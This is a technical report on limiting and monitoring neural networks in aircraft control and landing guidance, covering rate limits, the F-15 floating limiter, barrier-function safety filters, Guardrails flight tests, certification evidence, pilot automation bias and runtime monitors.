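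The safety assessment did not cover the enlarged system. Boeing's engineers considered only a three-second activation, which moves the stabiliser by up to 0.81 degrees, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). At that rate, the full 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds. AirInsight reproduces the finding that the simulator tests for the hazard assessment never included the full movement. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* links the missing tests to Boeing's classification of an unintended activation as "major". It also reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air crew took longer.

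The FAA (2020) explains how repeated MCAS commands could move the stabiliser further than the limit on a single command. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If the pilots used the electric trim switch to move it back, releasing the switch reset MCAS, which could issue the same command again after five seconds. If, for example, each activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots reversed only 1.5 of them, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of position after three rounds. Several such commands could move the stabiliser so far that the crew could not hold the nose up with the elevator, the smaller surface that the control column moves.

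Boeing's revised software uses both angle-of-attack sensors and activates at most once per high-angle event. It also stops moving the stabiliser before the pilot has too little elevator travel left to control pitch, so the limit depends on the pilot's remaining control. The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

The same mistake would be easy to make with the landing network. Its 5-metre limit must be measured from the radio beam, not from wherever the aircraft is when the network regains authority. Otherwise two engagements could move the aircraft 10 metres. If a developer raises a cap late in a project, the hazard assessment has to be redone with the new figure and repeated activations.

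### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how far the command can move in each computing cycle. If r is the fastest permitted change, Δt the length of a cycle and k the number of the current cycle, the new command is:

u_k = u_(k−1) + max(−r·Δt, min(r·Δt, u_network,k − u_(k−1)))

The software subtracts the last command it passed on from the network's new request, clamps the difference, and adds it to that last command. A sudden jump in the network's output therefore always reaches the aircraft as a ramp.

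Suppose the landing network's vertical-speed command can change by at most 0.25 metres per second each second, up to the cap of 0.5 metres per second. A wrong command then takes two seconds to reach the cap, and after four seconds the height error is 1.5 metres, compared with 2 metres without the rate limit. If the software then removes the command at the same rate, the error grows by another 0.5 metres over the next two seconds, reaching 2 metres. The rate limit makes the motion gentler and gives the monitor more time, but it reduces the final error only if the software removes a bad command faster than it lets one build up.

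A rate limit delays large, fast corrections from the network. When the aircraft needs one, as in a strong gust, the delayed correction can push the aircraft the wrong way and start an oscillation. A rate limit also does not protect against an error that grows slowly.

### The neural network on NASA's F-15

NASA and Boeing's Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which ran from 1999 to 2009, tested neural networks on a modified F-15 (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, 2026). In the first phase, networks estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic characteristics, but the flight controls did not make full use of those estimates. In the second, flown from 2006 to 2008, networks altered the control commands. Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, calls the arrangement a "limited authority system" in the slides *F-15 IFCS*.

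The system was meant to help a damaged aircraft fly normally. A conventional controller calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot and what control movements would produce that response. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, measured the remaining error and added a correction to the commanded angular acceleration. Each network was essentially a weighted sum of a few inputs (seven for pitch). Unlike the landing network, they kept learning in flight, adjusting their weights 80 times a second.

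The conventional control laws ran on four redundant channels, but the networks ran on a single computer. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues write that the team was most concerned about a "hardover", in which the network suddenly commands a large control movement and keeps commanding it. The first defence was a monitor that disconnected the network when speed, attitude, acceleration or another monitored quantity left its permitted range. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed just inside its limit, but the team still judged the response unacceptable.

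The team then wrote a "floating limiter", which checks the network's command rather than the aircraft's response:

1. When the network engages, the software sets an upper and a lower bound around its command. This window drifts slowly to stay centred on the command.
2. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow.
3. If the command moves in one direction faster than the window drifts, it reaches the edge, and the limiter holds it to the window's slower rate.
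4. A counter then starts and the network stops learning. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 in roll or yaw, the aircraft reverts to its conventional control laws.
5. A command beyond a fixed outer range causes immediate reversion.

The limiter therefore allows both small, quick corrections and large, slow ones, such as the gradual retrimming of a damaged aircraft. With the limiter, the same simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

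The settings were hard to choose because the network needed little authority on a healthy aircraft and a lot on a damaged one. The engineers allowed a slow drift when the network first engaged, changed it for the three seconds after a simulated failure, and then changed it again. In pitch, the permitted drift after some failures was 60 times the initial value. The engineers checked the settings by simulating a hardover at every half-second of each test manoeuvre, which took 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. They generally flew only manoeuvres whose predicted loads stayed within 80% of what the structure was designed to carry.

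#### What happened in flight

The software could simulate two kinds of damage on the real aircraft. One made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how the canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones, moved. The other froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that the network helped when the aircraft's stability was reduced. In the most severe case flown with the network, it raised the phase margin, which is how much extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, from 17 to 46 degrees. But the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its limit of −0.5. The aircraft followed its intended response more closely, but its stability margin at high frequencies shrank. The limits on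 individual weights did not directly limit their combined effect.

Tests with the frozen stabilator gave mixed results. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1, the best, to 10. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report that the network generally improved the response in pitch. But one pilot rated sideways control a 7 in two of the three cases with the network on. The same pilot had rated precise tracking a 3 or a 4 in those cases without the network. The aircraft had begun to roll from side to side as the pilot's corrections fell out of step with its motion, a problem called pilot-induced oscillation.

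Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking largely to one pitch weight and found that a larger roll weight would have cancelled it. The roll network never made that adjustment because all the roll errors during the oscillation fell inside a dead zone, a range of small errors that the learning software ignored. The engineers had set the dead zone as another safeguard, to stop the networks from learning from trivial errors. In pitch, one weight was usually at its limit during the formation task, and a looser limit might have allowed better tracking.

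*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) reports that the floating limiter caused no nuisance trips in normal flying but disconnected the network a few times when the pilots flew aggressively. Bosworth lists very aggressive pilot inputs as the only cause of safety disconnections in flight. The flights therefore showed how often the limiter interfered with a working network, but the evidence that it could contain a runaway one comes from simulation.

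The team had also hoped to limit structural loads directly by running a load model on board, but the flight control processor did not have enough memory. Bomben and colleagues add that the model would also not have been accurate enough, since engineers had to keep adjusting its limits after flights. The floating limiter needed no such model in flight, although the engineers relied on simulation to tune it. It would also suit a network with fixed weights, because it examines only the network's output.

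### Blending with a conventional command

Blending gives the network a share of the command and the conventional system the rest:

u = λ·u_network + (1 − λ)·u_conventional

The share λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.25, if the network wrongly commands 2 metres per second of extra descent and the conventional autopilot commands none, the aircraft descends 0.5 metres per second too fast. Blending reduces the error but does not limit it, since a wrong command of 8 metres per second would still produce an error of 2 metres per second. The network's command should therefore be capped before blending.

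One advantage of blending over a cap is that the conventional system counteracts the network's errors. Suppose the autopilot corrects height errors by commanding 0.2 metres per second of vertical speed for every metre the aircraft is off its path. With the same λ and a steady wrong command of 2 metres per second from the network, the aircraft drifts until the autopilot's share cancels the network's. This happens when 0.25 × 2 = 0.75 × 0.2 × z, at a height error z of about 3.3 metres. The error then stops growing even if no monitor trips. This protection requires the autopilot to measure height independently of the network and to be able to correct a steady error.

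The more serious weakness is that a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If a mast is straight ahead, the network might command a 20-degree bank to the left and the conventional system a 20-degree bank to the right. Either turn would avoid the mast, but blending them with λ = 0.5 gives zero bank, and the aircraft hits the mast.

Blending can also produce an unsafe command on an approach. If the network continues the descent at 3.7 metres per second while the conventional system begins a go-around at 5 metres per second of climb, an equal blend of the two commands is a climb of 0.65 metres per second. The aircraft neither lands nor climbs fast enough to be sure of clearing high ground beyond the runway. The set of safe commands is not convex, meaning that some commands between two safe ones are unsafe. Blending is suitable for small differences within one manoeuvre, such as two slightly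 different bank angles in the same turn. The software has to choose between landing and going around before it blends any commands.

### Filters that keep the aircraft in a safe set

A safety filter makes the smallest change to the network's command that will keep the aircraft in the safe set, where it can go on obeying its limits. One common method uses a control barrier function, written h(x), which is positive when the aircraft's state x is inside the safe set and zero at the edge. In each computing cycle the filter solves this problem:

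minimise (u − u_network)²
subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x), with u within the aircraft's control limits

The constraint limits how fast the margin h can shrink, and the limit tightens as h gets smaller. At the edge, where h is zero, the margin may not shrink at all. The constant α sets how fast the aircraft may approach the edge. To calculate dh/dt, the filter needs a model of how the aircraft responds, usually in the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u, where f describes the motion without control input and g the effect of the controls. The rate of change is then ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u), where ∇h is the gradient of h. Because this expression is linear in u, a computer can solve the problem quickly.

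For the landing aircraft, suppose the lowest acceptable path runs 5 metres below the intended one, and let h be the aircraft's height above that lower path. If the aircraft follows a vertical-speed correction u immediately, with upward positive, then dh/dt = u and the constraint becomes u ≥ −α·h. With α = 0.1 per second, the network can command up to 0.5 metres per second of extra descent when the aircraft is on the intended path, 0.2 when it is 2 metres above the lower path, and none when it is on the lower path. The constraint does not alter commands to climb.

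The filter at first allows the same maximum extra descent rate as the 0.5 cap. If nobody notices the error for 20 seconds, the cap alone would let the aircraft sink 10 metres below its path, while the filter would let it sink 4.3 metres. With the filter, the deviation would never reach 5 metres, however long a monitor took to detect that the network had degraded.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid if the real system deviates significantly from it. In the example, suppose the designer chooses α = 1 to give the network more freedom, and the aircraft's vertical speed lags about a second behind the command. If the network's output stays at 2 metres per second of extra descent, the filter does not intervene until 2 metres of margin remain, and the aircraft sinks about half a metre past the edge before recovering. With α = 0.1 and the same lag, it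 never crosses the edge. A lower α can make up for some error in the model, but it restricts the network much sooner.

The filter also depends on an accurate measurement of the aircraft's position. If the measured height is 2 metres too high, the filter will let the aircraft fly 2 metres below the intended minimum. When several limits apply, there may be no command that satisfies them all, for example if the aircraft must climb to avoid the ground but is already too slow to climb safely. The designer has to prove that such states are outside the safe set, or decide in advance which limit takes priority.

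### Taking control gradually near the limit

Finding a suitable h for a real aircraft is difficult because its controls can only do so much. Singletary and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty with a system called Guardrails, which blends commands but changes the shares according to the danger:

1. The software predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began now. In the F-16 flights, this was a level turn of 180 degrees.
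2. It finds the smallest safety margin h along the predicted path, and checks that the manoeuvre ends in a safe state.
3. It gives the primary controller, which can be a person or an AI system, the share λ = 1 − e^(−β·h), where β is a constant. (Singletary and colleagues use λ for the backup's share instead.)
4. It blends the two commands and repeats the process.

Far from any limit, the primary controller has almost all the control. At the limit its share is zero, and the aircraft receives only the backup command, which by construction keeps it safe. Singletary and colleagues use this property to prove that the aircraft cannot leave the safe set, provided the model is correct. Blending the commands this way also solves the problem of the mast, because as the aircraft flies towards it, the margin shrinks, the backup's share grows, and the aircraft turns right.

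For the landing network, the natural backup is the go-around. Suppose the aircraft must never go below 20 metres while the network has authority. A go-around from a normal approach uses about 6 metres, so the margin is 34 metres at a height of 60 metres and 4 metres at a height of 30. With β = 0.1 per metre, the network's share falls from 97% to 33% between those heights, even though nothing is wrong. With β = 1, the network still has 98% at 30 metres, but nearly all of the takeover then happens in the last 3 metres of margin, which a descending aircraft uses up in less than a second. The designer therefore has to choose β by weighing how early the takeover starts against how abrupt it is.

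The flight tests showed the same conflict. In September 2024, Guardrails flew five times on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test control software, and completed all 14 test points. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and the pilot always kept some control. In other tests, the pilot rolled towards a forbidden area and Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to the area's boundary. When the pilot moved away from a limit, Guardrails returned control to the pilot.

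Near the altitude limits, however, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the pilot and the backup countered each other's inputs. Giving the backup more control would have reduced the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues chose to preserve the pilot's authority. They also found that Guardrails began to act rather far from the altitude floor.

These results are stronger evidence for the method than for its use with a neural network, because a human pilot gave the commands in every test. Although the pilot was trying to break the limits, a faulty network could produce faster or stranger commands. The model treated the aircraft as a single point and left out wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. That is recoverable at 20,000 feet but could be fatal on an approach, so a version for landing would also need limits on airspeed and angle of attack.

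### What a certifier would need to see

Airworthiness standards generally assume that engineers can verify a controller directly. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines how a neural network with a safety filter could meet MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. The method it studies, active set invariance filtering, uses barrier functions to make the smallest necessary change to a command. The paper analyses an abstract design rather than an aircraft seeking approval.

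A safety argument usually holds that the whole system is safe if the controller and the vehicle each have certain properties. With a filter, the argument also depends on the filter's properties, but those required of the network and the vehicle are simpler. Rowanhill and colleagues analysed two sections of the handbook and identified two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet by the prescribed methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all of the system's functions. In both cases, testing every behaviour of the network is impractical.

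Their alternative is a structured argument that every command passes through the filter, that the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the safety constraints, and that it does so in time. Most of the supporting evidence concerns the aircraft and the filter:

- reviewed and approved definitions of the safety constraints
- models of the aircraft and of disturbances such as wind, checked against more detailed simulations
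- known delays, control rates and tracking errors
- a reviewed derivation of the barrier functions, and proof that one command can satisfy them all together
- tests of normal operation and of extreme cases

This takes a lot of work, but the amount does not grow with the network's complexity. The network still matters for certification even with the filter. Rowanhill and colleagues classed every function in their design as safety-critical except monitoring by the data recorder.

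For criterion 14.3.3, the argument covers only the hazards that the constraints prevent. A filter that keeps the landing aircraft above its lowest acceptable path does not stop it from making a well-controlled approach to a taxiway. To cover that hazard, the designer must add a lateral constraint and an independent source of position.

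## Keeping the network as an adviser only

In the advisory tier, the landing network only marks the runway on a display, while the autopilot follows the radio beam and the pilot lands by hand from 60 metres. A wrong marker does harm only if the pilot acts on it, for example by disconnecting an autopilot that was flying correctly to steer towards the marker.

The pilot's judgement therefore becomes part of the protection against the network's errors. If the worst outcome is major, that protection is allowed to fail at most one time in ten, so without a monitor, pilots would have to reject at least nine of every ten dangerously wrong markers.

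In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA describes two kinds of mistake by users of an AI system. In an error of commission, the user accepts a wrong output without evaluating it. In an error of omission, the user leaves a task undone because they think the system is doing it. With the landing network, an error of omission is more likely just after a change of tier. The pilot takes over at 30 metres when the network has full authority, but at 60 metres in the advisory-only tier. A pilot who forgot the change would leave the aircraft without valid guidance for eight seconds.

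### When advice is no safer than command

Taking away the network's control of the aircraft makes the aircraft safer if the fault lies between the network and the controls. For example, if the link to the autopilot fails, the network's position estimate is as accurate as before, so the marker is still useful.

A slow network also does much less harm on a display than in an autopilot loop. If an overloaded processor delivers each position one second late, a loop that corrects sideways errors at about 0.5 radians per second loses 29 degrees of phase margin, which could be enough to start an oscillation. On a display, the same delay puts the marker only 1 metre out of place if the aircraft is drifting sideways at 1 metre per second. The display software has to correct for turning, which is easy because the inertial sensors measure the turn. Without this correction, an aircraft yawing at 3 degrees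 per second would show the marker 3 degrees from the runway, which is only about 2 degrees wide from a height of 60 metres.

If the network gets the position wrong, it is as unsuitable for advising as it is for steering. The pilot may also be unable to check the marker, because the haze or snow that degrades the camera image also hides the runway from the pilot. In clear weather the pilot can easily check the marker but has little need for it.

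A network demoted to adviser is also less trustworthy than one designed for that role, because it advises mainly when something has gone wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a network marks the runway's position for the crew, misplaces it dangerously on one approach in 10,000, and drops to advisory-only on one in 200. If half of the errors fall on the advisory-only approaches, the marker is dangerously wrong on one in 100 of them. Crews will have learned to trust the marker on the other 199 approaches in every 200, where it is almost always right.

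### Deciding whether to keep the advice

A designer can compare the harm from wrong advice with the harm from having none. Let p be the probability that the marker is dangerously wrong, f the probability that the pilot follows a wrong marker, and q the probability that a pilot without a marker makes an equally serious error that a correct one would have prevented. The marker is worth keeping if:

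p·f < (1 − p)·q

Take f = 1 in 10 and q = 1 in 10,000. If the command link has failed and p is still 1 in 10,000, the marker prevents about ten times as many errors as it causes. If p has risen to 1 in 100, it causes about ten times as many as it prevents. The decision therefore depends on why the network lost its command:

1. If the position is still accurate and the fault is in the command path or the timing, keep the advice.
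2. If the position is less accurate but the size of the error is known, show the advice with its uncertainty.
3. If the fault affects only some phases of the flight, restrict the advice to the others.
4. If none of these applies, or the cause is unknown, remove the advice.

For the landing network, the results might look like this:

| Cause | What the display shows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Command link fails | Normal marker | The position is unaffected |
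| Position arrives up to 1 second late | Marker corrected for the aircraft's motion | The runway has not moved |
| Thin haze scatters the position by up to 5 m either way | A band 10 m wide | The band is still much narrower than the runway |
| Camera cannot resolve the runway well beyond 2 km | Marker only below 100 m | The aircraft is then within 2 km |
| Position is more than 10 m from the monitor's | Nothing | The marker may be dangerously wrong |
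| Camera blocked, monitor failed or cause unknown | Nothing | Nobody can say how wrong the marker is |

Showing an uncertainty band helps only if the band is narrow enough to use and the uncertainty estimate is reliable. A band 50 metres wide would cover the whole runway, so it would not help the pilot line up. Under fresh snow, the network might produce a narrow band in the wrong place, which would be worse than showing no band.

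The 10-metre limit should also be safe if the pilot follows the marker without question. It is safe sideways, because an aircraft 10 metres off the centreline would touch down with its outer wheels 8.5 metres inside the runway's edge. But it is too generous in height. On a 3-degree path, a height error of 10 metres moves the touchdown point by about 190 metres. If the aircraft normally touches down 300 metres past the start of the runway, flying 10 metres too low would move touchdown to only 110 metres past the start, and flying 10 metres too high would use up 190 metres of stopping distance. A vertical limit of 5 metres would halve the shift in either direction.

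### Letting the crew switch the network off

Issue 02 also suggests giving the user a way to switch off a learned function "to avoid being distracted by erroneous outputs". EASA lists this as one of two ways to reduce the risk that remains when a developer cannot fully explain a network or meet every objective for its training. The other is to monitor the output and fall back on a conventional system. The switch is optional under the guidance, and EASA does not let either measure make up for gaps in the safety assessment. Proposed Issue 03 could change this provision.

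A switch is useful when the pilot can see that the output is wrong, for instance if the marker keeps jumping between the runway and a nearby road. But the pilot has no reason to turn off a steady marker that is 15 metres from the centreline, so the aircraft still needs a monitor for errors of that kind.

EASA is stricter about AI systems that talk with the crew. It considers muting the system "neither sufficient nor acceptable" if speech recognition degrades. The system should offer another way to communicate, confirm that it works, and let the user return to speech when conditions allow. The stricter treatment makes sense if the crew needs the information. On a beam approach, the landing marker is an extra, so it can disappear without replacement. At a runway with no beam, it might be the crew's only guidance apart from their own view, so they would need a procedure for continuing without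 it.

Letting crews switch the marker off can also lead to disuse. A crew that turned it off during one hazy approach might leave it off for the rest of the week. The designer could prevent this by having the function turn back on at the start of each flight, provided it passes its checks.

### Over-reliance and disuse

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in aviation and similar settings has shown that it leads people to miss problems that conventional automation fails to flag, and to act on the automation's wrong advice. The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI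 more favourably. Rejecting a marker on an approach may take a lot of extra effort, because it may mean a go-around and a second attempt.

The closest recent study with pilots tested responses to false navigation data rather than AI advice. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), student and experienced pilots flew three simulated flights with false GPS positions. All of them seem to have assumed at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, and the most common bias was to look for evidence supporting that guess. Novices often overestimated the GPS's reliability despite visible inconsistencies, even though the students reported less confidence than the others. Experienced pilots were more cautious and more likely to make a radio call when unsure. This suggests that a pilot who sees the marker and the beam disagree could blame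 the beam and then look for reasons to keep believing the marker.

Other evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Three of the nine also used experts and realistic tasks, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. Several of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Pilots are experts with a great deal at stake, so they probably check advice more carefully than those workers did, though they have only seconds to do it.

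None of these experiments tested pilots with a misplaced runway marker, so a developer would have to measure how often pilots follow one. The design of *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) would suit this test. Cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public classified aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shapes of their wings and tails. In each of ten scenarios, they made a first choice, saw a recommendation, and could then change their minds. The recommendation came from a human or an algorithm, was given with high or low confidence, and was randomly right or wrong. A control group received no recommendation.

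Recording the first choice lets the developer separate two errors. Over-reliance is the share of people who were right at first and changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Disuse is the share who were wrong at first and kept their answer despite correct advice. If 29 pilots each saw one wrong marker and all rejected it, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that pilots like them follow fewer than one in ten wrong markers. But pilots who know the experiment is about wrong advice may be more suspicious than they would be in service.

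The test would also have to measure how quickly pilots reject the marker. In the example, the pilot takes over at a height of 60 metres and must recognise the error by 17 metres to have room for a go-around, allowing four seconds to react. That leaves about 12 seconds to recognise it. Correcting a 10-metre sideways error takes less than 2 degrees of bank if the pilot recognises it at the start of that period, but about 14 degrees if the pilot recognises it at 30 metres, when going around is safer.

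False alarms are a likely cause of disuse. Suppose a network warns of other aircraft, and a real hazard occurs on one flight in 1,000. If the network detects every hazard but gives a false warning on one flight in 50, only about one warning in 21 is real. A pilot could reasonably learn to ignore the warnings. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that TCAS II, the existing airborne collision-avoidance system, also often gives false alerts, which add to pilots' workload.

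### Safety nets for collision-avoidance networks

An advisory system can be as critical as one that controls the aircraft when the pilot has little time to question its advice. A collision-avoidance system advises the pilot to climb, descend or turn, and a wrong advisory could send the aircraft towards the one it should avoid. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II, chooses its advisories from a table that scores every action in every situation. Even a heavily reduced version of the table for turn advisories needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory.

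Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied how to correct such networks with a safety net, a small table that holds the right answer wherever the network is wrong. They used two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. The method has four steps:

1. Train the networks on every situation in the original table. The goal is to memorise a known table, so there is no need to hold back separate test data.
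2. Run the networks on every situation again and compare each advisory with the original.
3. Store the correct advisory for every situation in which they differ.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest one in the table. If the safety net contains it, use the stored advisory. Otherwise, use the network's.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Possible advisories | 5 | 9 |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
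| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

At 97.77% accuracy, the VCAS networks alone would give a different advisory from the table in about 800,000 situations. The safety net reduces that number to zero. A less accurate network would need a larger safety net, but the two together would match the table just as well. On a desktop processor, both systems took less than a tenth of a millisecond to produce an advisory, and ACAS X needs only about one per second.

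The guarantee covers only the situations in the table. If the 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that error places the other aircraft nearly 800 feet to one side of its true position. The original systems interpolated between neighbouring entries instead of rounding. An earlier safety net that Christensen and colleagues describe proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds and at the moment of closest approach.

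The safety net also cannot correct errors in the original table or in the measured position of the other aircraft. In HCAS, both aircraft are assumed to fly at a constant 200 feet per second. A version for the full range of speeds and distances would have roughly 10,000 times as many situations per network, and Christensen and colleagues warn against treating their memory figures as estimates for a real ACAS X. They argue that safety nets would meet several of EASA's objectives for verifying a network. The most critical uses would still be ruled out, because EASA will not initially accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels.

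This approach would not work for the landing camera. Even at 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible images, far too many to list, and no table of correct answers to compare them with. The landing network's advice therefore needs checking against a separate measurement, such as the radio beam.

### The first certifications

EASA does not appear to have certified a learned advisory system for the cockpit yet. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference lists the agency's AI work but does not mention one. That month, Ryan reported that EASA was examining ten AI systems at an event in Cologne, including one that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The ten systems were finalists in a competition and had not been certified.

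The Swiss company Daedalean, which has pursued certification for several years, carried out two joint studies with EASA on how to assure neural networks, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. The first dealt with visual landing guidance and the second with detecting other aircraft. In an old roadmap, Daedalean planned to certify landing guidance as a pilot's assistant at assurance level C in 2023, then upgrade it to level B in 2024 so that it could control the aircraft in an emergency landing. The company thus expected to need more assurance for a network that controls the aircraft than for one that only advises the pilot.

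Traffic detection is further along, but its planned date has slipped repeatedly. The same roadmap scheduled it for 2023. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. In June 2025, the trade publication AIN (2025) reported that regulators had completed two of four audits and that the company expected approval by the end of the year. The product for aeroplanes, PilotEye, scans for hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes, and alerts the pilot. It supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems, so the aircraft still has those if PilotEye fails. The pilots' association AOPA describes it as undergoing concurrent FAA and EASA certification.

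Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that the first approval might instead go to a system that warns of runway overruns. EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026, but it should not count as a learned adviser on present evidence. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) describes algorithms that use the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking ability and the state of the runway, but does not mention machine learning.

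## Detecting that the network has degraded

The aircraft can reduce the network's authority only if something detects that the network is no longer fit for its tier. Monitors can check for this at any point from the camera to the aircraft's motion. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors for vision-based landing into three types: those that check whether the aircraft is inside its ODD, those that reject images unlike the training data, and those that look for abnormal behaviour in the network's internal states or outputs. The list in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) also includes monitors of the aircraft itself.

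The table traces the data through the landing network's aircraft, with illustrative delays. The last column lists causes of missed detections, which are dangerous degradations that the monitor does not report in time.

| Monitor | Signal | Delay | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality and ODD | Brightness, blur, blockage, reported weather | 0.1 s for an image, up to an hour for a weather report | Blocked lens, darkness, fog | Conditions nobody listed |
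| Unfamiliar images | Distance from the training data | 0.1 s | Snow, unusual light | Familiar-looking images that give a wrong position |
| Network's own uncertainty | Predicted error, fit between the runway's corners | 0.1 s | Blur, one misplaced corner | Confident errors, all corners misplaced together |
| Independent sensor | Gap between the network's position and the radio beam's | 0.5 s for a jump, many seconds for a slow drift | Any error larger than the limit | Smaller errors, errors common to both |
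| Aircraft's motion | Path, attitude, acceleration | Several seconds | Anything that disturbs the flight | A smooth flight to the wrong place |

### Image quality and operating conditions

Conventional software can measure an image's brightness, contrast and blur before the network produces a position. It is harder to determine how much image degradation the network tolerates.

NASA researchers studied this with a network that helps keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centreline. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. Each run in the flight simulator took about three minutes, so the researchers could not try every combination of conditions. Their software, SYSAI, fits a statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to choose the next one,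 concentrating on the boundary between success and failure.

He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50. Runs that started to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than those that started to the right. With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm.

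In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann describe a network trained only on images from 9 am. Earlier images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that the network had never seen. They therefore added a rule that the system may operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. Checking the time is easy, but it doesn't detect the shadow itself. The rule would stop the system needlessly on a cloudy afternoon, and the shadow would appear at a different time on a runway pointing in another direction.

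The researchers also placed a black square on the simulated images to represent dirt on the lens. In most places it did little harm. Near the horizon, or close to the front wheel, it could make the system fail. A monitor that shut the network down for every speck would cause many false alarms, so He and colleagues designed one that takes the position into account:

1. Conventional software finds the blocked parts of the image.
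2. The monitor compares them with a map of the dangerous regions, which SYSAI produced in advance.
3. It adds up the blocked areas, giving more weight to the dangerous ones.
4. If the total is too high, the monitor checks that the blockage persists and that nothing else explains it, such as taxiing after dark.

The map is valid only for the network that produced it. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so a developer would need to make a new map after retraining.

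### Images unlike the training data

A developer cannot list every condition that might mislead a network, so a second kind of monitor checks only whether the image resembles the training data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, calls this check "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing a network's performance on new data.

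One common method uses the list of numbers, v, that an inner layer of the network produces for each image. If m is the average list for the training images and S is their covariance, which describes how the numbers vary together, the distance of a new image from the training data is:

d² = (v − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − m)

The covariance gives a difference more weight if the training images vary little in that respect. The monitor trips when d exceeds a limit that, say, 99.9% of ordinary images stay below. Another method runs several separately trained networks on the same image and measures how much they disagree, which takes several times as much computing.

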